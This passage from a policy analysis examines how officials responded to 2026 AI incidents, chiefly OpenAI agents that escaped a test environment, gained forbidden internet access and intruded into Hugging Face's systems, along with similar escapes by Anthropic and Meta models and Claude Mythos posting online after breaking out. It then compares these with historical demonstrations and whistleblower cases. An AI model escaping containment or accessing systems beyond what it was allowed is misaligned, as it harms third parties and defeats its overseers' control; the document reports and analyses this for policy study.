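The agents took a limited amount of private data from Hugging Face, and OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data. The damage was therefore small compared with what happened in Mexico.

### The response to OpenAI

Within three days, OpenAI faced pressure to say more. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) quoted Helen Toner of Georgetown University, who wanted the company to share "far more details" so that others could learn from the case. Anthropic searched its own records and found three incidents in which its models had left test environments and entered other organisations' systems. Meta disclosed a similar case on 6 August, and Anthropic added a fourth in September. By then Reuters had also linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in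 May. In McCubbins and Schwartz's terms, one fire alarm had prompted several police patrols. Without that alarm, Anthropic's first three cases would probably have stayed in its logs.

Two groups of officials wrote to OpenAI on 3 August. The leaders of the House subcommittee on cybersecurity asked its chief executive, Sam Altman, for a briefing and questioned how rigorously the company secured and monitored its tests. Fifteen Republican state attorneys general separately called the event "unprecedented and alarming" and demanded that OpenAI preserve all its data on the incident. They cited news reports that the company had missed several "red flags" beforehand.

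Three weeks later, OpenAI conceded part of that point in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August. The company called the incident a "warning shot" and wrote that an internal team had seen agents gaining forbidden internet access as early as late May. It admitted that some early signals should have led it to respond sooner.

Officials have had trouble finding out more. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that by early September members of Congress had demanded key records from OpenAI "to little avail". OpenAI did allow two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate, and they published an independent report on the models' behaviour. But their investigation covered only 18 days in June and July, and they agreed not to examine what a regulator would most want to know, which is how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked and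 how well it had handled the incident.

California had the strongest legal position, since OpenAI is based there and the state already had a law on frontier developers, SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, an official from the governor's emergency services office testified that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Winshell (2025) had pointed out in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that the law requires companies to report hacking only when someone suffers physical harm. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation. He later issued a subpoena covering a series of incidents, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. OpenAI has to answer the subpoena, but Bonta was using powers he already had, so the official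 response in Congress and the states scores 1.

OpenAI's own policies changed more. The company paused part of the training of its latest models, put its largest planned training run on hold, and began to require automated monitoring of more of its training and testing, including the kind of evaluation in which the models had escaped. These measures are voluntary and score 2. OpenAI attributed them to the incident and, separately, to the capabilities of Astra, a model it was preparing. It would probably have adopted some of them anyway, because it thought Astra might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks by itself.

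### OpenAI's request to California

On 21 August OpenAI asked California to make SB 53 stricter. *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026) quotes a company post that called for the law to "be amended to expand safeguards". *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wanted developers to monitor frontier models for serious incidents while still training or testing them. OpenAI defined these incidents as conduct that could bypass a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's development.

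The Hugging Face intrusion almost certainly prompted this proposal. The proposed definition closely describes the intrusion, and OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 only a year earlier. OpenAI may also have had other motives. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported one expert's view that costly new duties could slow OpenAI's competitors while OpenAI, which already had the necessary systems, absorbed the expense. That could be true of mid-sized rivals, but it is less plausible for small ones because the law's main duties fall on companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million.

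California does not seem to have acted on OpenAI's request, which came ten days before the legislature's deadline for passing ordinary bills that year. Mission Local's September account of the state's response mentions no amendment. Newsom's office replied to critics that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs", but announced no update. In November, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) was still examining the choices California faced in implementing the existing law.

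The legislature acted within one session after the 2002 payroll breach, but it had known about the breach since May and its own members were among the victims. The 2026 request scores 1, but the 2027 session will be a fairer test.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's name for AI. The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which belongs to SpaceX. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, explained, it describes four layers of control over frontier models:

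- internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and in use
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the internal team and the auditors, and makes sure the company fixes what they find

The text set no penalties and no dates. Trump called it "morally binding" and thought AI companies should police themselves. It scores 2.

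Several journalists connected the Accord to that summer's incidents. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) described it as Washington's response to "the most alarming run of AI safety failures yet". The timing fits, since the signing came ten weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, but the Accord's wording is stronger evidence. Under its first layer, companies should make sure that their models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways. The drafters probably had recent examples in mind, since they singled out this risk in a short document and three of the six signatories had just disclosed such incidents.

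However, federal officials were already working on something similar. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, dated the administration's turn towards caution to two directives in early June, six weeks before anyone outside OpenAI had heard of the intrusion. One was an executive order that, Newsday reported, let the government vet the most advanced models before release if their developers agreed. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, traced that order back to Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos in April. It also said that officials had reportedly finished a voluntary framework for frontier developers in early August, the last step the June order required, and then declined to publish it. So when the House subcommittee and the attorneys general were writing to OpenAI, the government had already more or less completed a voluntary scheme that it had ordered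 before the incident.

The prospect of a regulator also gave companies a reason to make their own promises. The News International's *Zuckerberg secretly pushed back on Trump's AI regulator plan* (2026) relayed an account of a phone call in the week of 17 August between Trump and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. They discussed a national AI regulator modelled on FINRA, the industry-run body that supervises American stockbrokers. Zuckerberg objected but did not ask Trump to drop the plan, arguing that the regulator's appointees should share the president's preference for light regulation. According to Constantin's *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* (2026), the White House was weighing two designs by early September, and industry would run the regulator in both.

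Zuckerberg then came up with the Accord, as *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) first reported. According to the fuller account in *'This is a start'* (Stan, 2026), he discussed the idea with House Speaker Mike Johnson when they sat together at a state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping, the week before the signing. He also raised it with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and sent around a draft before a White House lunch for technology executives. Five people familiar with the lunch confirmed the story to Politico. The leaders of Microsoft and Amazon also attended the lunch, but neither company signed the Accord.

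This history explains the form of the Accord much better than the Hugging Face intrusion does. A chief executive who had just argued against a strong regulator wrote the draft, so it was unlikely to contain fines. Outside audits had also been proposed before, in California's SB 1047, which would have required them every year but was vetoed by Newsom in 2024. The intrusion may still have contributed indirectly, by making a regulator look more likely and a pledge more attractive. Pressure that summer also came from a letter asking for a slowdown, signed by more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies.

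The White House would probably have obtained some voluntary commitment from the companies in 2026 even if OpenAI's models had stayed in their test environment. The intrusion is the best explanation for the clause on hacking, and it probably brought the signing forward. The New York Times also reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the hacks, but that report came too late to have been a trigger. It was published on the day of the signing, when the draft was already in circulation.

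The Accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the administration's AI task force met the six companies. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates they agreed. By 31 December each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls, though no date applies to the auditors' findings. By 31 January 2027 each should have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to hold a meeting of its independent board committee.

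These deadlines are only distantly connected to Hugging Face. They put dates on promises the companies made in September, and the obvious reason for adding them is that the Accord had none. The change may be small for OpenAI, which had already brought in METR and Redwood Research in July. The commitments remain voluntary, so the score stays at 2. It could rise to 4 if Congress or an agency later makes them compulsory, a possibility the Accord mentions.

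### Why the responses differed

The table puts the four cases side by side. The scores cover the United States only.

| Case | Who directed the attack | Reported harm | Who announced it | What followed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002, November 2025 | Chinese state hackers | Several successful intrusions | Anthropic | One shared hearing | 1 |
| Mexican agencies, December 2025 to February 2026 | An unnamed attacker | Hundreds of millions of stolen records | Security companies | Nothing visible | 0 |
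| JadePuffer, July 2026 | An attacker still at large | Ransomware attack | Sysdig | Nothing visible | 0 |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Nobody | Limited private data | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Letters, a state hearing, a subpoena, new company policies, part of the Accord | 2 |

The damage done does not explain which incidents drew a reaction. The Mexican breaches harmed far more people than the Hugging Face intrusion but drew almost none. OpenAI's models did show unusual skill by finding and using a previously unknown software flaw. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* suggests that this may be why officials pursued OpenAI and not Anthropic, whose incidents seemed less serious. That is possible, but fifteen attorneys general are unlikely to have compared the incidents by technical skill. They complained that OpenAI had "unleashed" an experimental system without "reasonable controls or oversight".

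A second explanation is that concern grew with each disclosure, and the Hugging Face case happened to come when officials had had enough. This must be partly right, given how much had happened since April. Accumulated concern may have been necessary for the response, but it was not sufficient. Officials did not react to Sysdig's JadePuffer report, which came out only twenty days before OpenAI's announcement, when nearly as much had already happened.

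Naming the victims was not enough to prompt a response either. Public accounts of the Mexican case identified the agencies that had lost their data, but those agencies were foreign. Hugging Face is based in New York, and American officials may care more about American victims. The comparison can't test this, because none of the four cases had a prominent American victim but drew no response.

Novelty is harder to judge because it depends on what counts as new. Anthropic had reported a state group using an AI model for most of an espionage campaign, and Sysdig believed JadePuffer was a first. The escape also had a precedent, since Anthropic disclosed in April that Claude Mythos had broken out of a test environment and, without instructions, posted on public web pages. But before July, officials had not seen a developer's own model escape from a test and then break into another company. That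 combination might explain their alarm.

It was also easy to retell. A Fortune reporter (2026) compared Hugging Face's 23-page account to a "strange, stapled sci-fi novel". The Mythos escape had much the same plot, but Anthropic described it deep inside a 244-page technical document, and it drew little attention. Even a simple story apparently needs to be told prominently. That may still not be enough, since GTG-1002 was a simple story about Chinese spies using an American chatbot, and newspapers covered it extensively.

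*What Makes a Warning Shot?* puts most weight on who reports an incident. It argues that the summer's incidents gained public attention partly because the AI companies, which have authority on the subject, stressed that they mattered. This explanation fits JadePuffer, Mexico and the April escape. It fits GTG-1002 less well, because Anthropic also publicised that incident prominently, but it got only one hearing.

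The difference may be that Anthropic was describing someone else's wrongdoing and OpenAI was describing its own. But OpenAI's first announcement presented the event as a partnership with Hugging Face to deal with a security incident. OpenAI said that the incident "should never have occurred" on 26 August, more than three weeks after the letters. Officials were therefore responding to the fact that the models belonged to OpenAI, not to a confession of negligence.

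The Hugging Face case offered someone to blame, which the grievance cycle requires. No criminal was involved, and the responsible company had an address in San Francisco where American officials could send a letter or a subpoena. In the earlier cases, officials could do little to a Chinese state group, and JadePuffer was still at large. They could reach the providers of the models used in Mexico, but an outside criminal had used those models to cause the harm.

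The five days between Hugging Face's announcement and OpenAI's on 21 July offer a small test of this explanation. OpenAI's announcement identified the culprit, but the intrusion, the victim and the damage were the same as before. The letters and the subpoena all came after that announcement. This supports the explanation only weakly, because five days is very little time for any official to act.

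Officials' pursuit of OpenAI had four possible causes, all present on 21 July: a responsible company within reach of American law, an attack that no human had directed, an American victim, and a leading developer calling the event unprecedented. Comparing four cases cannot show which of these mattered. The later disclosures by Anthropic and Meta are of limited help because they shared most of these features but were also less serious and less surprising. A better test would be a case in which criminals use an American company's model to do serious damage to a well-known American victim, and the company announces it prominently. If officials pursued that company as they pursued OpenAI, the lack of human direction would look much less important.

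## Demonstrations that a harm is possible

Suppose an engineer warns that hackers could destroy a power station's generator, and the utility's engineer disagrees. An official with no training in the subject has little basis for deciding who is right. If the official then watches someone destroy a generator by hacking it, the official can see that the attack is possible. Other engineers can also repeat the test, which they can't do with an expert's judgement.

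The utility can still reply that real attackers would lack the skill, or that protection would cost too much. A demonstration shows that a harm is possible but gives little idea of how likely it is, so opponents of a new rule can argue about the likelihood instead.

### The Aurora generator test

In March 2007 engineers at Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, destroyed a 27-ton diesel generator within minutes using only commands sent over a computer network. The generator shook and poured out smoke. The Department of Homeland Security paid for the test, codenamed Aurora, and officials and utility executives watched it on a screen nearby. The public saw the video that September, when CNN broadcast it.

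The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approved the first binding cybersecurity standards for the US grid in January 2008, after the video had aired on television, but the video did not prompt them. The North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC), the industry's standards body, had approved them in May 2006, ten months before the generator test. The commission did order NERC to tighten them, but its staff had already criticised the drafts in December 2006 for leaving utilities too much discretion.

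The standards became legally binding because of a blackout that cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada in August 2003. Congress responded with the Energy Policy Act of 2005, which made reliability standards for the grid mandatory and said that they should cover cybersecurity. Overgrown trees and faulty alarm software caused the blackout, and the idea of covering cybersecurity predated it, since NERC had adopted a temporary cybersecurity standard the day before. Utilities have since paid fines under the mandatory standards, including one of $10 million in 2019, so the law scores 5 on the outcome scale.

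Aurora itself scores 1. NERC sent utilities an advisory in June 2007 recommending protective measures, which they were free to ignore. House committees held hearings, and in 2010 the House passed a bill giving regulators emergency powers over threats to the grid, but the Senate never voted on it. Congress did grant the energy secretary similar powers in a 2015 highway bill, but little of that can be attributed to Aurora after eight years and many other cyberattacks.

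Secrecy probably weakened the test's effect. Utilities complained that they could not get enough detail to act on, and most had to trust the government's account of what the video meant. The department released about 840 pages on the test only in 2014, by mistake, in response to a request about an unrelated hacking campaign with the same name.

### The Jeep takeover

The Jeep demonstration was much more public. In July 2015 the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of a Jeep Cherokee on a highway in St. Louis while Andy Greenberg, a reporter for Wired, was driving it. From Miller's house, ten miles away, they turned up the radio and then cut the transmission, and the Jeep slowed to a crawl in traffic. Wired published the story on 21 July. Three days later Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million vehicles.

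Fiat Chrysler had known about the research for almost nine months. It had posted a fix as an optional download on 16 July, but owners had to find and install it themselves or take the car to a dealer. Publicity about the research then led to a recall.

In 2010 and 2011, researchers at the University of Washington and the University of California, San Diego, showed that they could take control of a General Motors car, eventually from a distance. They told the company privately and did not name it in public. General Motors issued no recall and took about five years to fix the problem completely.

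Fiat Chrysler also had a special reason not to dispute another defect. The federal road-safety regulator had held a public hearing on 2 July about the company's poor handling of earlier recalls, and on 26 July it announced a $105 million penalty. The company called the hacking recall voluntary, and the government had made no new rule, so the recall scores 2.

Congress did less. On the day Wired's story came out, Senators Ed Markey and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would have required regulators to set cybersecurity standards for cars. They cannot have got the idea from the Jeep demonstration, because Markey's staff had published a report on the same weaknesses in February. The bill never left committee, and neither did the versions the senators introduced in 2017 and 2019. The road-safety regulator published voluntary guidance for carmakers in 2016.

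The binding rule came in June 2020, when a UN forum that harmonises vehicle standards adopted Regulation 155. It requires carmakers to show that they manage cybersecurity risks throughout a vehicle's life before a model can be approved for sale. The European Union applied the regulation to new models in July 2022 and to all new vehicles in July 2024. Porsche stopped selling the petrol Macan there because its old design did not comply. The regulation scores 4, but the United States doesn't belong to the agreement behind it, so American drivers benefit only when carmakers use the same designs everywhere.

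It is hard to say how much the Jeep demonstration contributed to Regulation 155. The drafting group first met in late 2016 and grew out of the forum's work on automated driving, which would have needed cybersecurity rules sooner or later. The demonstration was well known in the industry by then and probably sped up the process. Europe could also act more easily because its authorities approve each model before sale and could add cybersecurity as a condition, whereas American carmakers certify their own vehicles and the regulator usually steps in afterwards.

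### The H5N1 experiments

In 2011, two laboratories funded by the US National Institutes of Health made H5N1 transmissible between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The laboratories were Ron Fouchier's in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin. The researchers wanted to show that the virus might one day evolve to spread through the air among people. They also unintentionally showed that a laboratory could make such a virus, and the rules that followed addressed this second danger.

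The first decision was whether to publish the two papers. In late 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended publishing them with some details removed. According to Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work*, officials called the board to Bethesda, Maryland, in early 2012 to consider revised drafts. A foreign government had judged one draft too risky to post or email. The board could no longer choose to remove details, so it had to decide between publishing the papers in full and not publishing them at all. Francis Collins, director of the National Institutes of Health, and Anthony Fauci, whose office there had funded the research, spoke in favor of publication.

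The board reversed itself and backed both papers, though six of its 18 voting members opposed Fouchier's. Michael Imperiale, a virologist on the board, told Undark that he found the public health argument compelling. Outside review had also made Fouchier's demonstration less alarming. Early reports had made his virus sound unstoppable and deadly, but the revised paper made clear that ferrets infected through the air had not died of it.

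Expert review was almost the only way to check the flu research. An official who doubts a car hack can ask someone else to repeat it, but having a second laboratory make the flu virus would have doubled the danger. So officials had to rely on manuscripts and on specialists who often knew the researchers and sometimes did similar work.

On 29 March 2012, as the board was meeting, the government issued its first policy on dual-use research of concern, which is biological work that could do serious harm if misapplied. The policy required agencies to review the research they funded for seven kinds of experiment on 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins, and to reduce any risks they found. It scores 3 because it did not cover privately funded work.

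Most of the policy predated the ferret experiments. A committee of the US National Academies had listed seven kinds of worrying experiment in 2003, and the advisory board had proposed an oversight system with a similar list in 2007. The proposal then went unadopted for almost five years, much as Kingdon would have expected. In an earlier demonstration, in 2005, government scientists rebuilt the flu virus that killed tens of millions of people in 1918. The board approved publication within days, and no oversight policy followed.

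The H5N1 papers differed in that the board had first tried to censor them, which turned a specialist question into an international dispute with a deadline. The experiments are almost certainly why the policy came out in 2012, but they explain much less of its content.

### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that surpassed all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. In a few weeks, it had found previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, including one that had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic explained in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that it would not release the model to the public. It gave access to about 50 organisations, including Microsoft, Google and JPMorgan Chase, so that they could repair important software before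 attackers had a similar tool.

A company that calls its product too dangerous to sell is also telling customers that it is very good. *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO* (Boak and O'Brien, 2026) reported that some industry experts suspected a marketing ploy. Newport argued in *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?* that people should almost entirely discount AI companies' claims until outsiders can verify them. Some first-hand evidence supported the sceptics. Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of the data-transfer program curl, got a chance to see what Mythos could find in it. *cURL Toe to Toe With Mythos*, a hostile blog post by flyingpenguin, quotes him as saying he saw "no evidence" that Mythos did better than earlier tools.

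Demonstrators before Anthropic also had something to gain. Miller and Valasek had jobs at Uber within weeks of the Jeep story. Their motives did not affect whether the Jeep could be hacked, and Fiat Chrysler, which had a strong incentive to find a mistake in their work, recalled the cars. The objection that a demonstrator stands to profit is strong when the public has only the demonstrator's word, but much weaker once someone with nothing to sell gets the same result.

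The UK AI Security Institute supplied such a result for Mythos within days. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. Mythos succeeded 73 percent of the time on expert-level exercises in breaking into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model could do these exercises before April 2025. The second test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which the institute estimated would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to complete the attack, finishing it in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model.

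The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether Mythos would get into a well-protected system. The result is therefore compatible with Stenberg's view. Developers and automated tools had been examining curl for years, and a model can add little there and still be dangerous to a badly run company network.

Anthropic found a way to make the rest of its evidence checkable. Publishing unrepaired flaws would have helped attackers, so for many of these flaws it published a cryptographic hash, a short code that is computed from a text but does not reveal it. When the company later releases the details, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that Anthropic had them in April. But Anthropic still decided who could use the model, so outsiders could test it only with the company's permission.

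### From announcement to executive order

The Trump administration had reason to disbelieve Anthropic. In February they had fallen out over a military contract because the company wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use its models for fully autonomous weapons or surveillance of Americans. Trump told federal agencies to stop using Claude, and Anthropic sued the government. Yet David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser and a frequent critic of the company, said on his podcast that this time the danger was "more on the real side". On 17 April the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. A spokesperson called the meeting "both productive and constructive", according to Dawn's *White House hosts 'productive' visit with Anthropic CEO* (2026).

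By early May the White House was considering an executive order. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported that the options included a formal government review of new models, though some officials wanted the government to have early access without the power to block releases. On 6 May Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, went further and compared the models to drugs, which the FDA can keep off the market. He said in an interview, covered in Claims Journal's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026), that companies might release such models only after "they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug".

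Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* printed the leaked draft of the order Trump was due to sign on 21 May. Under the draft, developers could voluntarily give the government access to a powerful model for up to 90 days before sharing it with "trusted partners", the organisations that would get it before everyone else. Under a separate clause, nothing in that section authorised compulsory licensing or approval.

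Trump called off the signing about three hours before the ceremony, with some executives already on their way to Washington. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) attributes this to a call from Sacks, who relayed fears that a voluntary review would turn into a licensing requirement and help China catch up. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) also names Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg among those who lobbied against the draft. By contrast, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump allies had asked for mandatory testing days earlier.

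Trump signed the order in private on 2 June. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) matches the May draft almost word for word. The lobbying firm BGR found two notable differences. The government's early access fell from 90 days to 30, still longer than the 14 that some in the industry wanted, and the secretary of commerce joined the list of officials to consult. Sean Cooksey, a managing director at BGR, thought Sacks had won the delay but "lost the war when practically the same document was signed".

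The 60 lost days matter less than they seem. In Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026), Sacks called the cut "a game changer" because companies could now take part without delaying a release. Thirty days is probably enough to measure how dangerous a model is. It's too short to repair many of the flaws the model finds, judging by Project Glasswing, whose partners were still finding flaws two months after the launch. But the trusted partners would make most of the repairs, and their own head start begins after the government's. Neither text limits how long the partners' head start can last.

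A longer review would also have given officials no way to act on what they found, because both versions left the decision to release with the developer. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, asked in the same article what the government meant to do with a model it received 30 days early. The serious loss was the power to refuse a release, which Hassett had floated on 6 May and which was no longer in the text by the time Sacks called.

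The order scores 3 because it directs the cybersecurity agency to issue binding directives for civilian government networks and sets deadlines for agencies. The section on AI developers would score 2 at most by itself, because it only invites companies to volunteer.

### How much of the order Mythos explains

The order doesn't mention Mythos, but it is close to Project Glasswing with the government as a partner. It sets up a clearinghouse to find software flaws and distribute repairs, gives trusted partners early access to dangerous models, and is meant to get the same tools to rural hospitals and community banks.

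Part of it was already under way. *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (Axios, 2026) cites a source who said that officials had been working before Mythos on a plan for the Pentagon to lead safety tests of AI that governments use. The Commerce Department was also testing OpenAI's and Anthropic's models under voluntary agreements. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues see continuity with the testing pledges President Biden obtained from developers in 2023. Some order on federal cyber defence would probably have come in 2026 anyway.

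It is harder to imagine a president who had promised to leave the industry alone including the order's section on early access to new models without Mythos. But Jack Clark, Anthropic's policy chief, expected other companies to have similar systems within a few months. If he was right, a different model would have led the government to address early access by the autumn, and Mythos brought the section forward by perhaps half a year.

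The word "voluntary" soon looked doubtful. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's newer Mythos and Fable models. The Brennan Center (2026) called the result a "chaotic federal ban on foreigners" using Claude Fable 5, the publicly available version of Mythos 5. According to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the controls took both models away from the public altogether. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request and waited until July for approval to release it widely.

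The think tank calls this licensing in all but name. That fits the behavior of OpenAI, which must have had Anthropic's experience in mind. But the government used existing powers to impose export controls on one company, and OpenAI complied with a request, so there was still no general rule that a developer could read, obey or challenge in court. The score therefore stays at 3. It also became harder to accuse Anthropic of profiting from the alarm it had raised, since it was the first company to lose a product when the government became more vigilant.

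The framework the order called for has not made things clearer. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in August that a company would have to limit its own employees' access to a model during the 30-day review, and that the framework covers only closed models, whose developers keep the underlying files to themselves. It leaves out open models, which anyone can download and run. Clark had predicted in April that Chinese open models would match Mythos a year to 18 months after its American rivals did. By mid-October, the government had still not published the framework, as Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions*.

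## Whistleblowers

Outside researchers can prove that a car can be hacked, but they usually need an insider to prove that the carmaker already knew about the weakness and decided not to fix it, since the evidence is in emails, test results and minutes that the company has no duty to publish.

Officials can easily ignore outsiders who lack evidence from inside an organization, even when the outsiders are right. Between 2000 and 2008, the financial analyst Harry Markopolos repeatedly told the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that Bernard Madoff's investment returns were too good to be real. He had worked this out from the returns Madoff's funds advertised and had no records from inside the firm. The SEC never found the fraud, which came out only when Madoff confessed.

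Documents also affect who gets the blame. An accidental harm may lead only to a repair, but if documents prove that managers knew about the harm and carried on, the public has someone to be angry with.

### Dangers that break no law

Most whistleblower laws protect people who report lawbreaking. California's general law is typical. It forbids employers to punish an employee for reporting what she reasonably believes is a violation of the law, as LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains. This works well for fraud, but hidden harms are often lawful because legislators haven't noticed them yet. An engineer who thinks her company's new model could help someone build a weapon may not be able to name any law the company is breaking, so the protection is little help to her.

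A few laws also protect reports of dangers that break no law. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but only by government employees. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, found that New York was the exception among the states in protecting private employees who report such dangers. California's general whistleblower law also excludes contractors, whom AI companies often hire to test their models for dangerous behaviour.

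### Thirty famous cases

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines what happens to people who report wrongdoing. Beri and Baker drew 30 cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one kept by the Government Accountability Project, an American charity, and the other by Wikipedia. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. For each one, the researchers spent about 90 to 180 minutes filling in 58 fields from interviews, news reports and academic articles.

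At least 27 of the 30 whistleblowers were insiders. Employers or others retaliated against 57 to 67 percent of them (the ranges allow for cases where the record is unclear). 20 to 30 percent lost their jobs unjustly, and at least four people received death threats. Whistleblowing damaged about half of their careers and helped 17 to 30 percent.

Half of the whistleblowers first reported the problem inside their organisation, but at least 83 percent made their last report to someone outside it. This suggests that managers did nothing, so employees went to regulators or journalists. A list of famous whistleblowers will exaggerate this pattern, because an employee whose manager quietly fixes the problem never becomes famous. Beri and Baker point out that an earlier study, which did not depend on famous cases, found the same shift from internal to external reporting. The shift is therefore probably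 real, though perhaps weaker than in their data.

They also warn that they sampled only successful disclosures. This means their data can't show how often whistleblowing works. They counted a disclosure as successful if it had some effect on the wrongdoing, even if no new rule followed. Four better-known disclosures give some idea of when a rule does change.

### Edward Snowden

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), gave journalists thousands of secret documents. One was a court order requiring the phone company Verizon to hand over its customers' call records every day. Two years later Congress passed the USA Freedom Act, which stopped the NSA from collecting such records in bulk. The act left the records with the phone companies and required the agency to request those connected with a particular person, account or device.

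Snowden's disclosures were almost certainly necessary for this law. Before June 2013, the public did not know that the programme existed in that form, so Congress could not have been responding to public anger about it. Senators had tried to narrow the underlying provision of the Patriot Act as early as 2005. Senator Ron Wyden, who knew about the programme from classified briefings, warned in 2011 that Americans would be angry when they learned how the government was interpreting the Patriot Act, but he could not reveal that interpretation.

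The best evidence comes from an earlier leak about the same programme. In May 2006 USA Today reported, from unnamed sources, that the NSA was collecting Americans' phone records. Two of the companies it named denied taking part, and the newspaper later conceded that it could not confirm their role. Congress did not restrict the programme. In 2008 it gave phone companies immunity from lawsuits over an earlier surveillance programme, and in 2011 it extended the Patriot Act provision for four years without changing it. The 2006 report had no documents behind it, whereas nobody could deny the Verizon order once newspapers had printed it. That can't explain the whole difference in outcome, because the mood in 2006 was also more favourable to surveillance.

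It also helped that the provision was due to expire on 1 June 2015, so Congress had to vote on it, and that a federal appeals court had ruled that May that the programme went beyond what the law allowed. The ruling depended on the leak, because the American Civil Liberties Union could use the Verizon order to show that the government had collected its records. In February 2013, four months before the leak, the Supreme Court had thrown out a challenge to a related programme because the plaintiffs could not prove that anyone was monitoring them. The USA Freedom Act scores 3 on the outcome scale because it mainly binds the government.

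Private companies faced more severe consequences in Europe. Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, used Snowden's revelations to argue that Facebook should not send his data to the United States. The Irish data protection commissioner refused to investigate, so Schrems went to court. In October 2015 the EU's highest court struck down Safe Harbor, the arrangement that more than 4,000 companies used to transfer personal data across the Atlantic. Schrems had filed 22 complaints against Facebook before Snowden's revelations, so he would surely have kept litigating without them. But he won on the question of American surveillance, and the Irish judge who sent the case to the EU court had relied on Snowden's account of it. The same court struck down Safe Harbor's replacement in 2020, and in 2023 Ireland fined Meta, Facebook's parent company, €1.2 billion for continuing its transfers. This scores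 5.

A court can act on a hidden harm before voters organise, because only one plaintiff with enough evidence is needed to bring a case. Snowden's disclosures provided that evidence.

### Frances Haugen and Peiter Zatko

Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook, copied tens of thousands of pages of internal research and gave them to the Wall Street Journal, which began publishing stories based on them in September 2021. Instagram's researchers had written on a 2019 slide, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." Facebook replied that the figure covered only girls who already had such problems. Parents and psychologists had long suspected this kind of harm, but they could not have shown that the company's own researchers had reported it internally.

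The EU's Digital Services Act and Britain's online safety law would almost certainly have passed without Haugen, although people often connect her with the EU law. The Digital Services Act requires large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. The European Commission proposed it in December 2020, nine months before the first story, and Britain had also published a draft of its law before Haugen spoke publicly. She spoke to the European Parliament while it was still amending the Act, and she may have strengthened the provisions on children and on researchers' access to data. But the Commission's draft already gave approved researchers access to platforms' data, and the Parliament had called for limits on targeted advertising in October 2020.

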